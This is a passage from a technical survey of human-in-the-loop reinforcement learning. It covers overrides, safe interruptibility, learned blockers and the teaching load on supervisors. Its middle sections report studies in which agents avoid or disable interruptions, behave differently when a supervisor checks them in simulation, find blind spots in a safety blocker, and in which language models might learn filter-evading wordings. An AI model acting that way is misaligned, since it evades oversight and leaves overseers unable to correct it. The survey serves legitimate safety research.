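The operator never acts alone here and never formally hands over control. This becomes a problem when the operator wants something that is not on the robot's list. Suppose a colleague reaches in front of the green parcel, and the operator swings the joystick 40 degrees to the left to avoid the hand. If k is still 0.71, the arm keeps heading about 3 degrees to the right. Capping k at 0.5 would send it 10 degrees to the left, but the robot would help less the rest of the time. People also react to the help itself. Kelly and colleagues cite aircraft research in which pilots who knew that an automatic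 system was modifying their inputs pushed harder, so that pilot and system worked against each other.

Blending also complicates learning, because the robot could train on either the executed movement or the operator's command. The executed movement of 17 degrees comes mostly from the robot's own prediction, so training on it would reinforce any error in that prediction with every repetition. The operator may have kept the command to 10 degrees because they expected help, and a policy that reproduced it alone would miss the parcel. A designer who records the command, the robot's prediction and k separately can at least tell, after a failure, whether the command or the prediction was wrong.

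## What an agent learns from being overridden

When a teacher takes over in HG-DAgger, the program records who was driving and trains the agent on the part the teacher drove. An agent that learns from rewards by trial and error may get no such record. If a supervisor replaces its action, the agent enters a different state, collects a different reward and updates its estimates as usual. Depending on the update rule, it can learn to ignore overrides, rely on them, or avoid the places where they happen.

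Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so it earns a bigger reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so half of its trips outside earn nothing. This gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

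### Adding a supervisor to the decision problem

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes situations where an agent's actions are overridden, using a modified-action Markov decision process. This keeps the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process and adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. If nobody interferes, this probability equals π(a | s).

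A teacher who rules out some actions is a simple case. If Z is the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed actions, then

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This has the same effect as the guidance that ruled out a left turn at the junction. Langlois and Everitt use "virtual policy" for the rule the agent has learned and "empirical policy" for the behaviour that results after any replacement of its actions.

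The function takes the whole policy as its input, so the supervisor can react to what the agent would do in other situations or to what happens inside the agent's neural network. The function can also describe unintended interference, such as a faulty motor or errors from compressing a policy to fit a small computer.

### Four learning rules under the same supervisor

Q-learning and Sarsa both update the value of the action just executed, which may have been the supervisor's choice:

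$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma X - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here α is the learning rate and X is the value given to the next state, s′. The methods differ only in how they calculate X.

Suppose the left corridor now leads to a busy hall. The robot can cross the hall fast for a reward of 10, cross it slowly for 7, or wait for an escort and earn 2. The right-hand corridor avoids the hall and earns 6. When the robot tries to cross fast, a supervisor makes it wait nine times out of ten. For simplicity, the example leaves out discounting.

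Under Q-learning, X is the value of the best action available in s′. When the supervisor makes the robot wait, the program updates the value of waiting, since that is what the robot did, and this value settles at 2. The value of crossing fast changes only when the supervisor allows it, one time in ten, and settles at 10. The calculation doesn't include how often the supervisor overrides the robot, so at the junction the program values the hall at 10, as if the robot were certain to carry out its best action there. The robot turns left, tries to cross fast, and earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 on average.

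Langlois and Everitt prove this in general. The equation Q-learning solves contains the rewards and the environment's responses but not P_A, so its solution is the best policy for the problem without a supervisor. Q-learning converges to that policy as long as the agent keeps executing every action in every state.

Sarsa uses the value of the agent's next action instead of the value of the best one. With a supervisor present, the next action could mean the one the policy picked or the one the agent executed. Langlois and Everitt call the first version Virtual Sarsa. It converges to the same values as Q-learning, provided the agent gradually stops exploring. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, so its value for the hall is 2.8 and the robot turns right. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not the one about to happen. The values in the hall therefore remain 10, 7 and 2, and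 if the robot did end up there, it would still try to cross fast.

A direct reward maximiser has no Q-values. It tries out whole policies and keeps the one with the highest total reward:

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

This total includes every effect of the supervisor, so the best policy is to turn left and cross slowly.

| Learner | Value X given to the next state | Value of the hall | What the robot does | Average reward |
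|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest Q(s′, b) over all actions b | 10 | Left, tries to cross fast | 2.8 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Q(s′, a′), where the policy picks a′ | 10 | Left, tries to cross fast | 2.8 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Q(s′, a′), where the agent executes a′ | 2.8 | Right | 6 |
| Direct reward maximisation | None; it compares whole policies | None | Left, crosses slowly | 7 |

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which an agent may work around a supervisor. It can steer towards states where overrides restrict it less, as Empirical Sarsa does by avoiding the hall, or it can change its policy so that it no longer triggers them. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive to do only the first, a direct reward maximiser has an incentive to do both, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have an incentive to do neither. In the hall, the reward maximiser crosses slowly, as the supervisor wanted,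 but the same incentive would favour fooling the supervisor if that earned more reward.

An agent can also come to rely on being overridden. Suppose a teacher always steers a robot back when it heads for the edge of a loading bay. A direct reward maximiser earns the same reward whether or not it steers itself, so it has no incentive to learn to steer and may drive off the edge the first time the teacher is away. Q-learning learns from the teacher's choice because it credits the good outcome to steering, the action the robot executed.

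Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable policy to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the supervisor intervenes only if the policy picks a particular action with probability 1. As long as the probability is below 1, that action looks best to the agent. Once it reaches 1, the override makes the action look bad, and the agent prefers another one.

### A supervisor who checks in simulation

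Langlois and Everitt tested the four kinds of learner on a task with a flaw in its reward. The agent chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the other one. Completing the job properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters the real task, the supervisor runs its policy in simulation and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3.

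Each learner trained 100 times, for ten million steps each time, and always ended with the same policy. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor stopped them every time. The rewards imply that they averaged about −2.6 a run, compared with 1.8 for an agent that always chose reality and did the job properly. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, averaging about 0.6. All three began by doing the job properly in reality, because of how the program broke ties, and training then moved them to policies that earned less.

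Langlois and Everitt used an evolution strategy to maximise reward directly. This method makes random changes to a policy and favours those that raise the total reward. The agent learned to behave differently when the supervisor was checking and earned the most reward, but the method needed far more training data than the others.

Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best choices here, even though they earned the least, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed. This helps only while the supervisor keeps watching, since these agents never stop trying to exploit the flaw and would succeed as soon as the checks ended.

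### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced two small tests of how an agent responds to interference. In the off-switch test, the agent crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. The direct route passes through a narrow corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the run ends. By taking a longer route, the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more points on average, but the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

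Leike and colleagues tried two neural-network learners. A2C, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, learned to press the button, although this made a difference of only about 4 points. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, left the button alone, but only after they changed the program to update the value of the action the agent executed during an interruption instead of the one it had proposed.

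The other test has gold worth 50 points and, on the way to it, a flask of whisky worth 5. An agent that drinks the whisky then takes a random action 90 per cent of the time and has trouble reaching the gold, so the best plan is to walk around the flask. Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, drank the whisky. Q-learning values each state by the best action available there, and the best action after drinking is still to walk straight to the gold. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update, it avoided the whisky.

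Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with their four learners, on a smaller whisky grid.

| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each learner therefore failed one of the tests. An agent that ignores a supervisor who replaces its actions will also ignore damage that does the same. If a steep ramp left the delivery robot's steering erratic, a Q-learner could keep using the ramp, because it would plan as if the steering still worked.

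Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between their learners to whether each was off-policy or on-policy. An off-policy method, such as Q-learning, can learn the value of one policy while following another, while an on-policy method learns about the policy it follows. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but still behaved like Q-learning. The learners' behavior in these tests depends on which next action the update uses.

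Designers can choose how an agent treats a kind of interference by choosing which action the program records. Suppose the program in the hall recorded "cross fast" whenever the robot tried to do so, even if the supervisor made it wait. The value of crossing fast would settle at 2.8, below the 7 for crossing slowly, so a Q-learner would cross slowly. The interference would then count as part of how the environment responds. Langlois and Everitt suggest recording the whisky's effects in this way while treating the off switch as an override. This works only if the interference depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it would fail with a supervisor who also considers the agent's behaviour in other states. Real damage to a robot may also be less of a problem than the whisky test implies, since the robot's program will often record the command it sent and not the movement that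 followed.

Q-learning's indifference weakens when each update includes rewards from several real steps, which is another common design choice. Leike and colleagues had Rainbow use the reward from only one real step before relying on its estimates of future reward. With three real steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the updates included some of the consequences of drinking it. Longer updates would presumably also make an agent more sensitive to a human supervisor.

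### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions during learning, the policy it learns approaches the best one for a world with no further interruptions. An agent that maximizes its reward under interruptions does not generally meet this definition, because it may learn to avoid them.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" makes an interruption change what the agent does instead of what it observes, so the agent's record looks as if it had decided to follow another policy for a while. When someone interrupts the agent, it follows an interruption policy, such as "stop" or "back away from the cliff", with probability θ, and its own policy otherwise. This is control sharing again, with θ in place of β. θ must stay below 1 at first and rise towards 1 over time, because an agent that is always interrupted in the same place can never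 find out what its other actions there would have achieved.

One schedule that satisfies Orseau and Armstrong's proof is θ = 1 − 1/√n, where θ is the probability that the agent obeys the stop button and n is the number of times it has been in that state. On the 100th visit, the agent would have a 10% chance of ignoring the button, and on the 10,000th, a 1% chance. The proof needs θ to rise this slowly because it covers any pattern of interruptions, including constant interruption. If the operator rarely pressed the button, θ could rise faster.

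Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under these conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible. Ordinary Sarsa is not, but becomes so if its update uses the action that the uninterrupted policy would have taken next, a rule Langlois and Everitt later call Virtual Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong also show that even an ideal agent, which learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. This counters the claim that a sufficiently capable agent must resist being switched off, although no real computer could run the ideal agent. Leike and colleagues also mention agents that stay uncertain about their own reward, the idea behind the off-switch game.

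The proof requires the supervisor to occasionally allow every action, including the dangerous ones it is meant to block. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) shows that permanently blocking an action can leave an agent with a worse policy than it could have found. In the hall, if the supervisor stopped every attempt to cross fast, the agent's estimate of the value of crossing fast would never change. A Q-learner that started with an estimate of 0 would cross slowly, while one that started with 20 would keep trying to cross fast. Chen proposes blocking an action according to how the agent reached the state. For example, a robot that may malfunction after two right turns in a row would be blocked from turning right only when it had just done so. Whether the agent can still find the best policy depends on the restriction, and Chen's method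 for checking this in advance works only in a known environment with no randomness.

Safe interruptibility can also fail when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is so close behind that he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars down, so Bob's car learns to follow closely enough that Adam never brakes. If it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't, even though he still has full control of his own car. The problem arises even if each car's learning method is safely interruptible on its own.

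El Mhamdi and colleagues find that Q-learning can avoid this if every agent observes all the others' actions and learns values for their combined actions. Agents that see only their own actions need a signal when someone has interrupted another agent, so that they can discard the affected experience.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Safe interruptibility keeps the agent from learning about the supervisor's preferences. But in practice, a supervisor who stops a dangerous action usually wants the agent to stop trying it. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose a program that sits between the agent and its environment and can change the agent's actions and the states and rewards it receives. The program treats the agent as a black box, so it works with any learning method. But the agent cannot ask questions, and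 the person cannot adapt the teaching to what the agent already knows.

In one example, an agent walks around a grid where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and stepping into lava gives −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program keeps it where it is and sends it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent receives this penalty for the action it proposed and becomes less likely to try it again, but it gets no signal that a person stepped in.

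Abel and colleagues also show how a person with imperfect knowledge can decide what to block. Suppose the person's estimate of every action's value is within β of the truth. If the program blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate, it never blocks the best action, and every action the agent executes is within 4β of the best in value. For example, with β = 0.5 and a highest estimate of 3, the program blocks actions with estimates below 2. An action estimated at exactly 2 may be worth 1.5, and the best action may be worth 3.5, a difference of 2, or 4β. Losses of this size can add up over a long run.

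Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this kind of blocking with deep-learning agents on three Atari games. The catastrophes to prevent were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. One of two researchers from the team watched every frame for about four and a half hours, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones, and penalized the agent each time. The team then trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over the supervision.

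Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When supervised by the person and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Pong, the same Blocker also prevented every catastrophe when used with different agents, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden area.

Agents in a comparison group received the penalties without being blocked, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often the supervised Pong agent still tried to enter the forbidden area. It did so about once in 80 episodes, even after it had mastered the game. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze the policy and removed its randomness. While the agent kept learning, it gradually forgot how bad the forbidden area was and eventually tried again. A penalty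 can therefore make a dangerous action rare, but the Blocker has to stay in place to stop the remaining attempts.

Road Runner was harder than Pong because the agent could gain points by getting past the Blocker. By dying at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more easily than on the second. In Pong, the forbidden area was worth no extra points. An early version of the Blocker prevented most deaths in Road Runner at first, but after 16 million frames the agent's random exploration led it to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker did not intervene, presumably because this looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from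 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without supervision, but never reached zero.

"Trial without Error" estimates the person's time as the seconds per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The time was this short only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. An agent that had already learned to avoid them would attempt one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, so supervision would take at least a year.

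### Policy-gradient training

Many current agents, including language models that developers train with rewards, learn by policy-gradient methods. These adjust the policy's probabilities directly. The basic version, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters w after each action in proportion to

$$G\,\nabla_w \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

where G is the total reward that followed. If the outcome was better than average, the action becomes more likely. (Subtracting the average reward from G leaves the expected change the same and makes learning steadier.)

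The proof that Q-learning ignores overrides does not apply here, because G contains no maximum over next actions. G is the reward the agent actually collected, including the effects of any later overrides. This gives the agent a reason to avoid places where a supervisor stops it, which is consistent with A2C pressing the button that disabled the interruption.

The effect of an override on the present action again depends on what the program records. If it records the proposed action, crossing the hall fast earns an average reward of 2.8 and crossing slowly earns 7, so the robot learns to cross slowly. If it records the executed action, the rule updates the policy using choices the policy did not make. The program then records fast crossings only when the supervisor allowed them, always with a reward of 10. In a calculation for this example, with rewards measured against the average, the average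 update moves the policy towards crossing slowly in most cases. But if the policy already chooses to cross fast more than about 84 per cent of the time, it becomes fixed on crossing fast.

Langlois and Everitt also found that REINFORCE behaves unlike their other learners. They gave it three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an override that made the agent execute mostly the actions to which its policy gave the lowest probability. The evolution strategy adapted to the override by learning to favour the worst action, and averaged 0.55. Q-learning ignored the override, chose the best action every time and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE did neither. It split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, the lowest of the three. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

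For language models, the recorded action is normally the text the model wrote. If a filter blocks a command, the model receives an error message or a lower reward, as if the environment had responded badly. Training should then favour whatever earns the most reward with the filter in place, which might be a permitted way of doing the job or a wording that the filter misses. The agent that found a blind spot in the Road Runner Blocker was a policy-gradient learner too.

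Some recent robotics methods are designed to learn from overrides. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one, RLIF, which treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward and learns off-policy. It does not assume that the person's corrections are close to optimal, which is useful given how often *Q-OIL* found them no better than the robot's own action. RLIF deliberately gives up safe interruptibility, because an override that arrives as a penalty changes the values that even a Q-learning agent learns. An agent that could keep the person from noticing a problem would also escape the penalty. Another method, HIL-SERL, stores the corrections from human takeovers alongside the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and learns from them again later.

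*UniIntervene++* goes further and proposes a system in which an intervention agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand control back. This agent learns at the same time as the policy it supervises, and a person can still take over as a last resort. The system should considerably reduce the work of supervision, but because the agent and the robot's policy adapt to each other, the policy could learn to influence when the agent steps in, much as Bob's car learned to keep Adam from braking.

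## What teaching costs the teacher

Supervising a learning agent takes a person's time, whether that person drives, speaks or only watches for trouble. Najar and Chetouani expect executed demonstrations to burden the teacher more than instructions do. This expectation treats the teacher's load as one quantity, though it is intuitive. User studies have measured different parts of that load, with mixed results.

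### Five parts of the load

Time on task is the time the teacher spends driving, speaking or pushing. Attention is the time during which they can't look away, even if their hands are idle. Physical effort matters most when somebody moves a robot arm by its joints. Skill is the practice a teacher needs before their signals are useful. Switching is the time and concentration a teacher loses when they stop other work to help the agent and later return to it.

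A poor interface also gives the agent worse recordings to learn from. *Characterizing Input Methods* (2019) cites earlier work showing that people who move a robot arm by hand add unnecessary movements, and other work on the problems that inconsistent demonstrations cause in teleoperation.

### Fifty practice runs

Suppose the delivery robot needs 50 practice runs of 60 seconds each. A teacher who demonstrates every run with a joystick drives for 50 minutes. A teacher who gives five two-second instructions per run speaks for a little over 8 minutes in total, one-sixth as long. But they still have to watch for all 50 minutes, because they need to see each junction coming to say "right" at the proper moment.

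The teacher can stop watching only if the robot asks for help, but then the time spent switching between tasks also counts. If each request takes the teacher 10 seconds to look up, work out where the robot is and later find their place again in their own work, five requests per run take 5 × (10 + 2) = 60 seconds, as long as the run itself.

| How the teacher works | Driving or speaking | Watching or switching | Total |
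|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates every run | 50 min | None separately | 50 min |
| Watches and gives five instructions per run | 8 min 20 s | 41 min 40 s | 50 min |
| Answers five requests per run | 8 min 20 s | 41 min 40 s | 50 min |
| Answers one request per run | 1 min 40 s | 8 min 20 s | 10 min |

If switching took only 3 seconds, five requests per run would take about 21 minutes in total, so the benefit of requests depends heavily on what else the teacher is doing. The table also uses 50 runs for both ways of teaching, but an agent that learned less from each instructed run might need more. If it needed 80, its instructor would have to watch for 80 minutes.

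General instructions avoid the watching, but the teacher has to spend time writing them before the first run.

### Asking people how hard it was

A clock measures time but not strain. For strain, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100, where a higher number means more load, so 100 on the performance scale stands for failure. People then go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and pick from each pair the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it. With ratings r and weights w, the overall score is

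$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Many researchers leave out the weights and average the six ratings. The weights can matter a good deal when the tasks are as different as driving a robot and talking to it. If two staff members try both and give identical ratings but disagree about which scales matter, their weighted scores can differ even though their unweighted averages are the same.

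| Scale | Driving | Speaking | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 50 | 55 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 60 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 60 | 1 | 4 |
| Performance | 30 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Effort | 55 | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Frustration | 45 | 50 | 2 | 2 |

Ana's scores are 53 for driving and 36 for speaking, while Ben's are 46 and 52. Speaking is clearly easier for her and slightly harder for him, so a study of which kind of load a teaching method reduces should report the scales separately.

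Studies of robot teaching often use only part of the NASA-TLX questionnaire to avoid tiring participants, so their results are answers to single questions, not NASA-TLX scores. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) is one attempt to do without participants, and describes forecasting human workload by simulating agents.

### Demonstrating can feel easy

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons compared four ways of teaching with 144 online participants. Half taught a simulated lunar lander to touch down upright between two flags. They demonstrated by piloting it with the keyboard, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a video of a landing, chose the better of two videos, and used a slider to mark the best part of a video. The other half did the equivalent with captions for photographs. Everyone tried all four methods, with five questions for each.

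To measure the load on teachers, Koppol and colleagues asked them to rate the mental effort of each method on a nine-point scale after using it. While teaching, the teachers also had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, on the theory that a person with less attention to spare reacts more slowly.

The lander participants rated marking the best part of a video as the hardest method and piloting as among the easiest. When they ranked the methods at the end, they put piloting first. This is surprising if load depends on how much the teacher has to do, since a pilot chooses one of four actions at every moment. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people use mental shortcuts and do not consider all the possible flights. But people also reacted to the pink circle significantly more slowly while piloting than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

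Both findings can be true of the same person, who may find piloting pleasant and straightforward but have little attention left for anything else. The rating is probably the better guide for an employee who spends an hour only teaching a robot, and the reaction time for one who must also answer the telephone. The two measures are harder to reconcile in the caption task, where people reacted fastest during the method they rated hardest, which was marking the parts of a photograph that justified its caption. Koppol and colleagues think the extra time people spent on this method may have given them more chances to respond to the circle.

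Nobody in this experiment gave instructions, so it does not directly test Najar and Chetouani's comparison. It does undermine the assumption that a method is easier on the teacher if it requires fewer inputs. The lander's four keys were easy to use, and people might rate demonstration less favorably with a seven-jointed arm.

### Moving an arm without performing

In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (2012), Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues recruited 34 students with no experience of robotics or machine learning to teach a humanoid robot called Simon by moving its right arm. In trajectory teaching, the robot recorded the whole movement. In keyframe teaching, it recorded only the positions at which the teacher said "Record frame", and later joined them up. A keyframe teacher can therefore hesitate or fumble between positions without spoiling the demonstration.

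Each student taught skills with a physical goal, such as putting a block through a hole, and gestures, such as a salute. Trajectory teaching worked better for the goals, with 16 of the 34 students achieving full success, against 9 with keyframes. Among students who gave only one demonstration, 15 succeeded with trajectories and 5 with keyframes. The main problem with keyframes was that students forgot to record the positions that would steer the arm around an obstacle. For gestures, two animation experts tended to prefer the keyframe results, although only the difference in how close the movement came to perfection was statistically significant. Akgun and colleagues attribute this preference partly to the difficulty of moving a seven-jointed arm smoothly.

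The students rated the two methods about equally for feel, naturalness, ease and enjoyment, but they practised differently. They could practise moving the arm before recording, and 17 of the keyframe practice sessions involved hardly any movement, compared with 4 of the trajectory sessions. Some of the effort of a trajectory demonstration therefore came before the recording, and a count of demonstrations would not include it. That practice may also partly explain the better results.

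Akgun and colleagues also had 22 of the students edit keyframes by voice, with commands such as "Next frame" and "Modify this frame". Ten succeeded when they edited their own demonstration, and 14 when they began with a ready-made skill that was off by a few centimetres. Practice may have helped, since everyone did these exercises last, and the ready-made skill may have been a better starting point than their own demonstrations. The result still suggests that teachers could save effort by repairing part of a movement instead of performing all of it again.

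### Naming an action or judging it

It seems harder to say what an agent should do than to say whether it did well, because judging doesn't require knowing the right answer. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) tested how people cope with each in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Twenty students with no machine learning experience watched an agent learn the mountain car task. Ten could recommend accelerating left or right for the next step, and the agent always obeyed. The other ten could approve or disapprove of the step it had just taken. Participants had half a second per step to press a key, and could stop when they thought the agent had learned or when they grew tired.

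The students who named actions gave advice in more than twice as many steps as the other group, and their advice was about twice as accurate. Most students in both groups said they were content with the time they had put in. People who gave instructions were evidently willing to do more, although this does not mean their load was low.

Bignold and colleagues think that the difference in accuracy between instructions and judgements comes largely from delay. An instruction to accelerate right that arrives a moment late applies to the next step, where accelerating right is usually still correct. But if a student presses "wrong" a moment late, the judgement applies to a different action, because an untrained agent chooses almost at random. Instructions were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes.

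Bignold and colleagues told every participant the winning strategy beforehand, which made naming the right action unusually easy. They also counted differences as significant at p-values up to 0.1146, while most researchers use a cutoff of 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of advice were alike. The differences in accuracy and number of steps meet the 0.05 cutoff. The difference in the share of steps that received advice does not (p = 0.11), and neither does the students' impression that the agent followed instructions better than judgements.

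### Who can teach, and how quickly

A household robot may be meant for people with limited mobility, who may be able to instruct it but not demonstrate a task. They can also give instructions without speech or gestures. Najar and Chetouani describe work by Mathewson and Pilarski in which electrical signals from a person's muscles served as instructions to a prosthetic arm. Other people cannot rely on spoken instructions, for example because the robot's software does not recognise their speech reliably. A robot that accepts only one kind of signal will therefore exclude some people.

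Lack of skill also prevents some people from teaching by demonstration. Zhang and colleagues compare the teacher to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still improve the athlete's performance. Somebody who has never flown a helicopter may be able to say that a landing was too fast, but a learner would do badly if it relied on that person's demonstrations.

In fast tasks, demonstrating works better than giving spoken instructions. Suppose a car moves at 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres an hour, and an instruction takes two seconds to say. The car covers 20 metres before the teacher finishes speaking, and if it had started to skid, the instruction would be out of date. A driver with a hand on the wheel can correct a skid continuously. The delivery robot, at one metre per second, covers only two metres, so the teacher can still say "right" in time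 by speaking a little before the junction.

A teacher can still use speech at high speed by giving instructions about something further ahead, such as "take the next exit". The agent then has to steer by itself, so an instruction saves the teacher effort only to the extent that the agent already has the skill to follow it.

### Spending a limited amount of advice

Designers can also ration the teacher's attention. An advice budget limits how many times the teacher may advise the agent, so the timing of the advice matters. Torrey and Taylor studied such budgets in 2013. The simplest plan is to give all the advice at the start, when the agent knows least, but this wastes advice on choices that hardly matter.

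Another plan is to advise only where a mistake would be expensive, which the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values can indicate:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

At the junction, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the gap between the best and worst actions is 2. At the top of a staircase, where one action makes the robot fall, the values might be 2, 1 and −50, a gap of 52. A teacher with a budget of ten pieces of advice and a threshold of 20 advises at the staircase but not at the junction. If the threshold is too low, the teacher runs out of advice early, and if it is too high, some advice goes unused. A program acting as teacher can calculate the gap, but a person has to estimate it.

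The advice budget lasts longer if the teacher speaks only when the agent is about to make a mistake. If the agent would choose badly at one in four of the important moments, ten pieces of advice cover about 40 such moments instead of ten. But the teacher has to check the agent's intention at all 40, so the rule saves advice but requires more attention, as in the fifty practice runs.

A budget on interruptions, like the one in ThriftyDAgger described earlier, limits the demand on the teacher's attention more directly by setting how often the robot may call for help. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available, and higher during training than in regular use.

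### One person and several robots

Hoque and colleagues also timed the ten people who supervised three simulated robots, and found that how much a supervisor does can differ from how much attention the job requires. Participants had to keep watching the robots with HG-DAgger, but the other methods let them play cards until a chime signaled that help was needed.

| Method | Interventions | Time spent driving | Length of session | Card pairs found |
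|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 533 s | 793 s | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 448 s | 613 s | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 415 s | 610 s | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 365 s | 626 s | 33.0 |

Under both HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, people spent about 260 seconds of the session not driving. With HG-DAgger they spent those seconds watching video of the robots, and with ThriftyDAgger they found 33 pairs of cards. (HG-DAgger's sessions lasted longer partly because the computer needed more time to draw all three robots at once.)

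Afterwards, the participants rated each method from 1 to 5 on two of the NASA-TLX scales, mental demand and frustration. HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger scored worse than the other two. People found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once, and they were annoyed that SafeDAgger interrupted often, in situations that seemed very similar. Bignold and colleagues report a similar reaction in an earlier study by Cakmak and Thomaz, where a stream of questions led some teachers to "lose track of what they were teaching".

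Judging by people's ratings and card scores, frequent switching seems to have irritated them more than it slowed their play. They found about 6.4 pairs per minute they were free to play with SafeDAgger, 6.5 with LazyDAgger and 7.6 with ThriftyDAgger, although SafeDAgger interrupted more than twice as often as LazyDAgger. These rates are rough, because there were only ten people and their scores varied widely.

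The same data can be used to estimate how many robots one person could supervise. With ThriftyDAgger, people controlled the robots for about 179 of the session's 350 steps, or 60 steps (17 per cent of the session) per robot. At that rate, five robots would occupy a supervisor for 85 per cent of the session, and six would need slightly more time than the session has. Robots would have to wait well before that point, because their requests overlap. If each robot needs help 17 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then at least two need it at once about 8 per cent of the time in a group of three and 20 per cent in a group of five. In the study, each of the three robots already stood idle for an average of 26 steps. A car in traffic often cannot wait as these simulated robots did, so a company that runs a vehicle fleet has to plan for simultaneous requests.

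Better policies reduce how often each robot needs help, and instructions that cover several robots at once reduce the supervisor's work. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019), ten people used a group of robots to move an object to a goal. In one task they could only control up to four robots individually, and in the other they could also command the object. They reported a lower mental load when they could command the object. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study had only ten participants, all in their twenties. The benefit also depends on robots that can work out for themselves which of them should push where.

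## How much a demonstration or an instruction tells the agent

Comparing how long two teachers work makes sense only if the agent learns about the same amount from each minute, and it usually doesn't. A member of staff who drives the robot's arm for 20 seconds produces a large file, but most of it may be useless to the agent, while the single word "right" from another member of staff may be all it needs.

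### Raw data, information and generality

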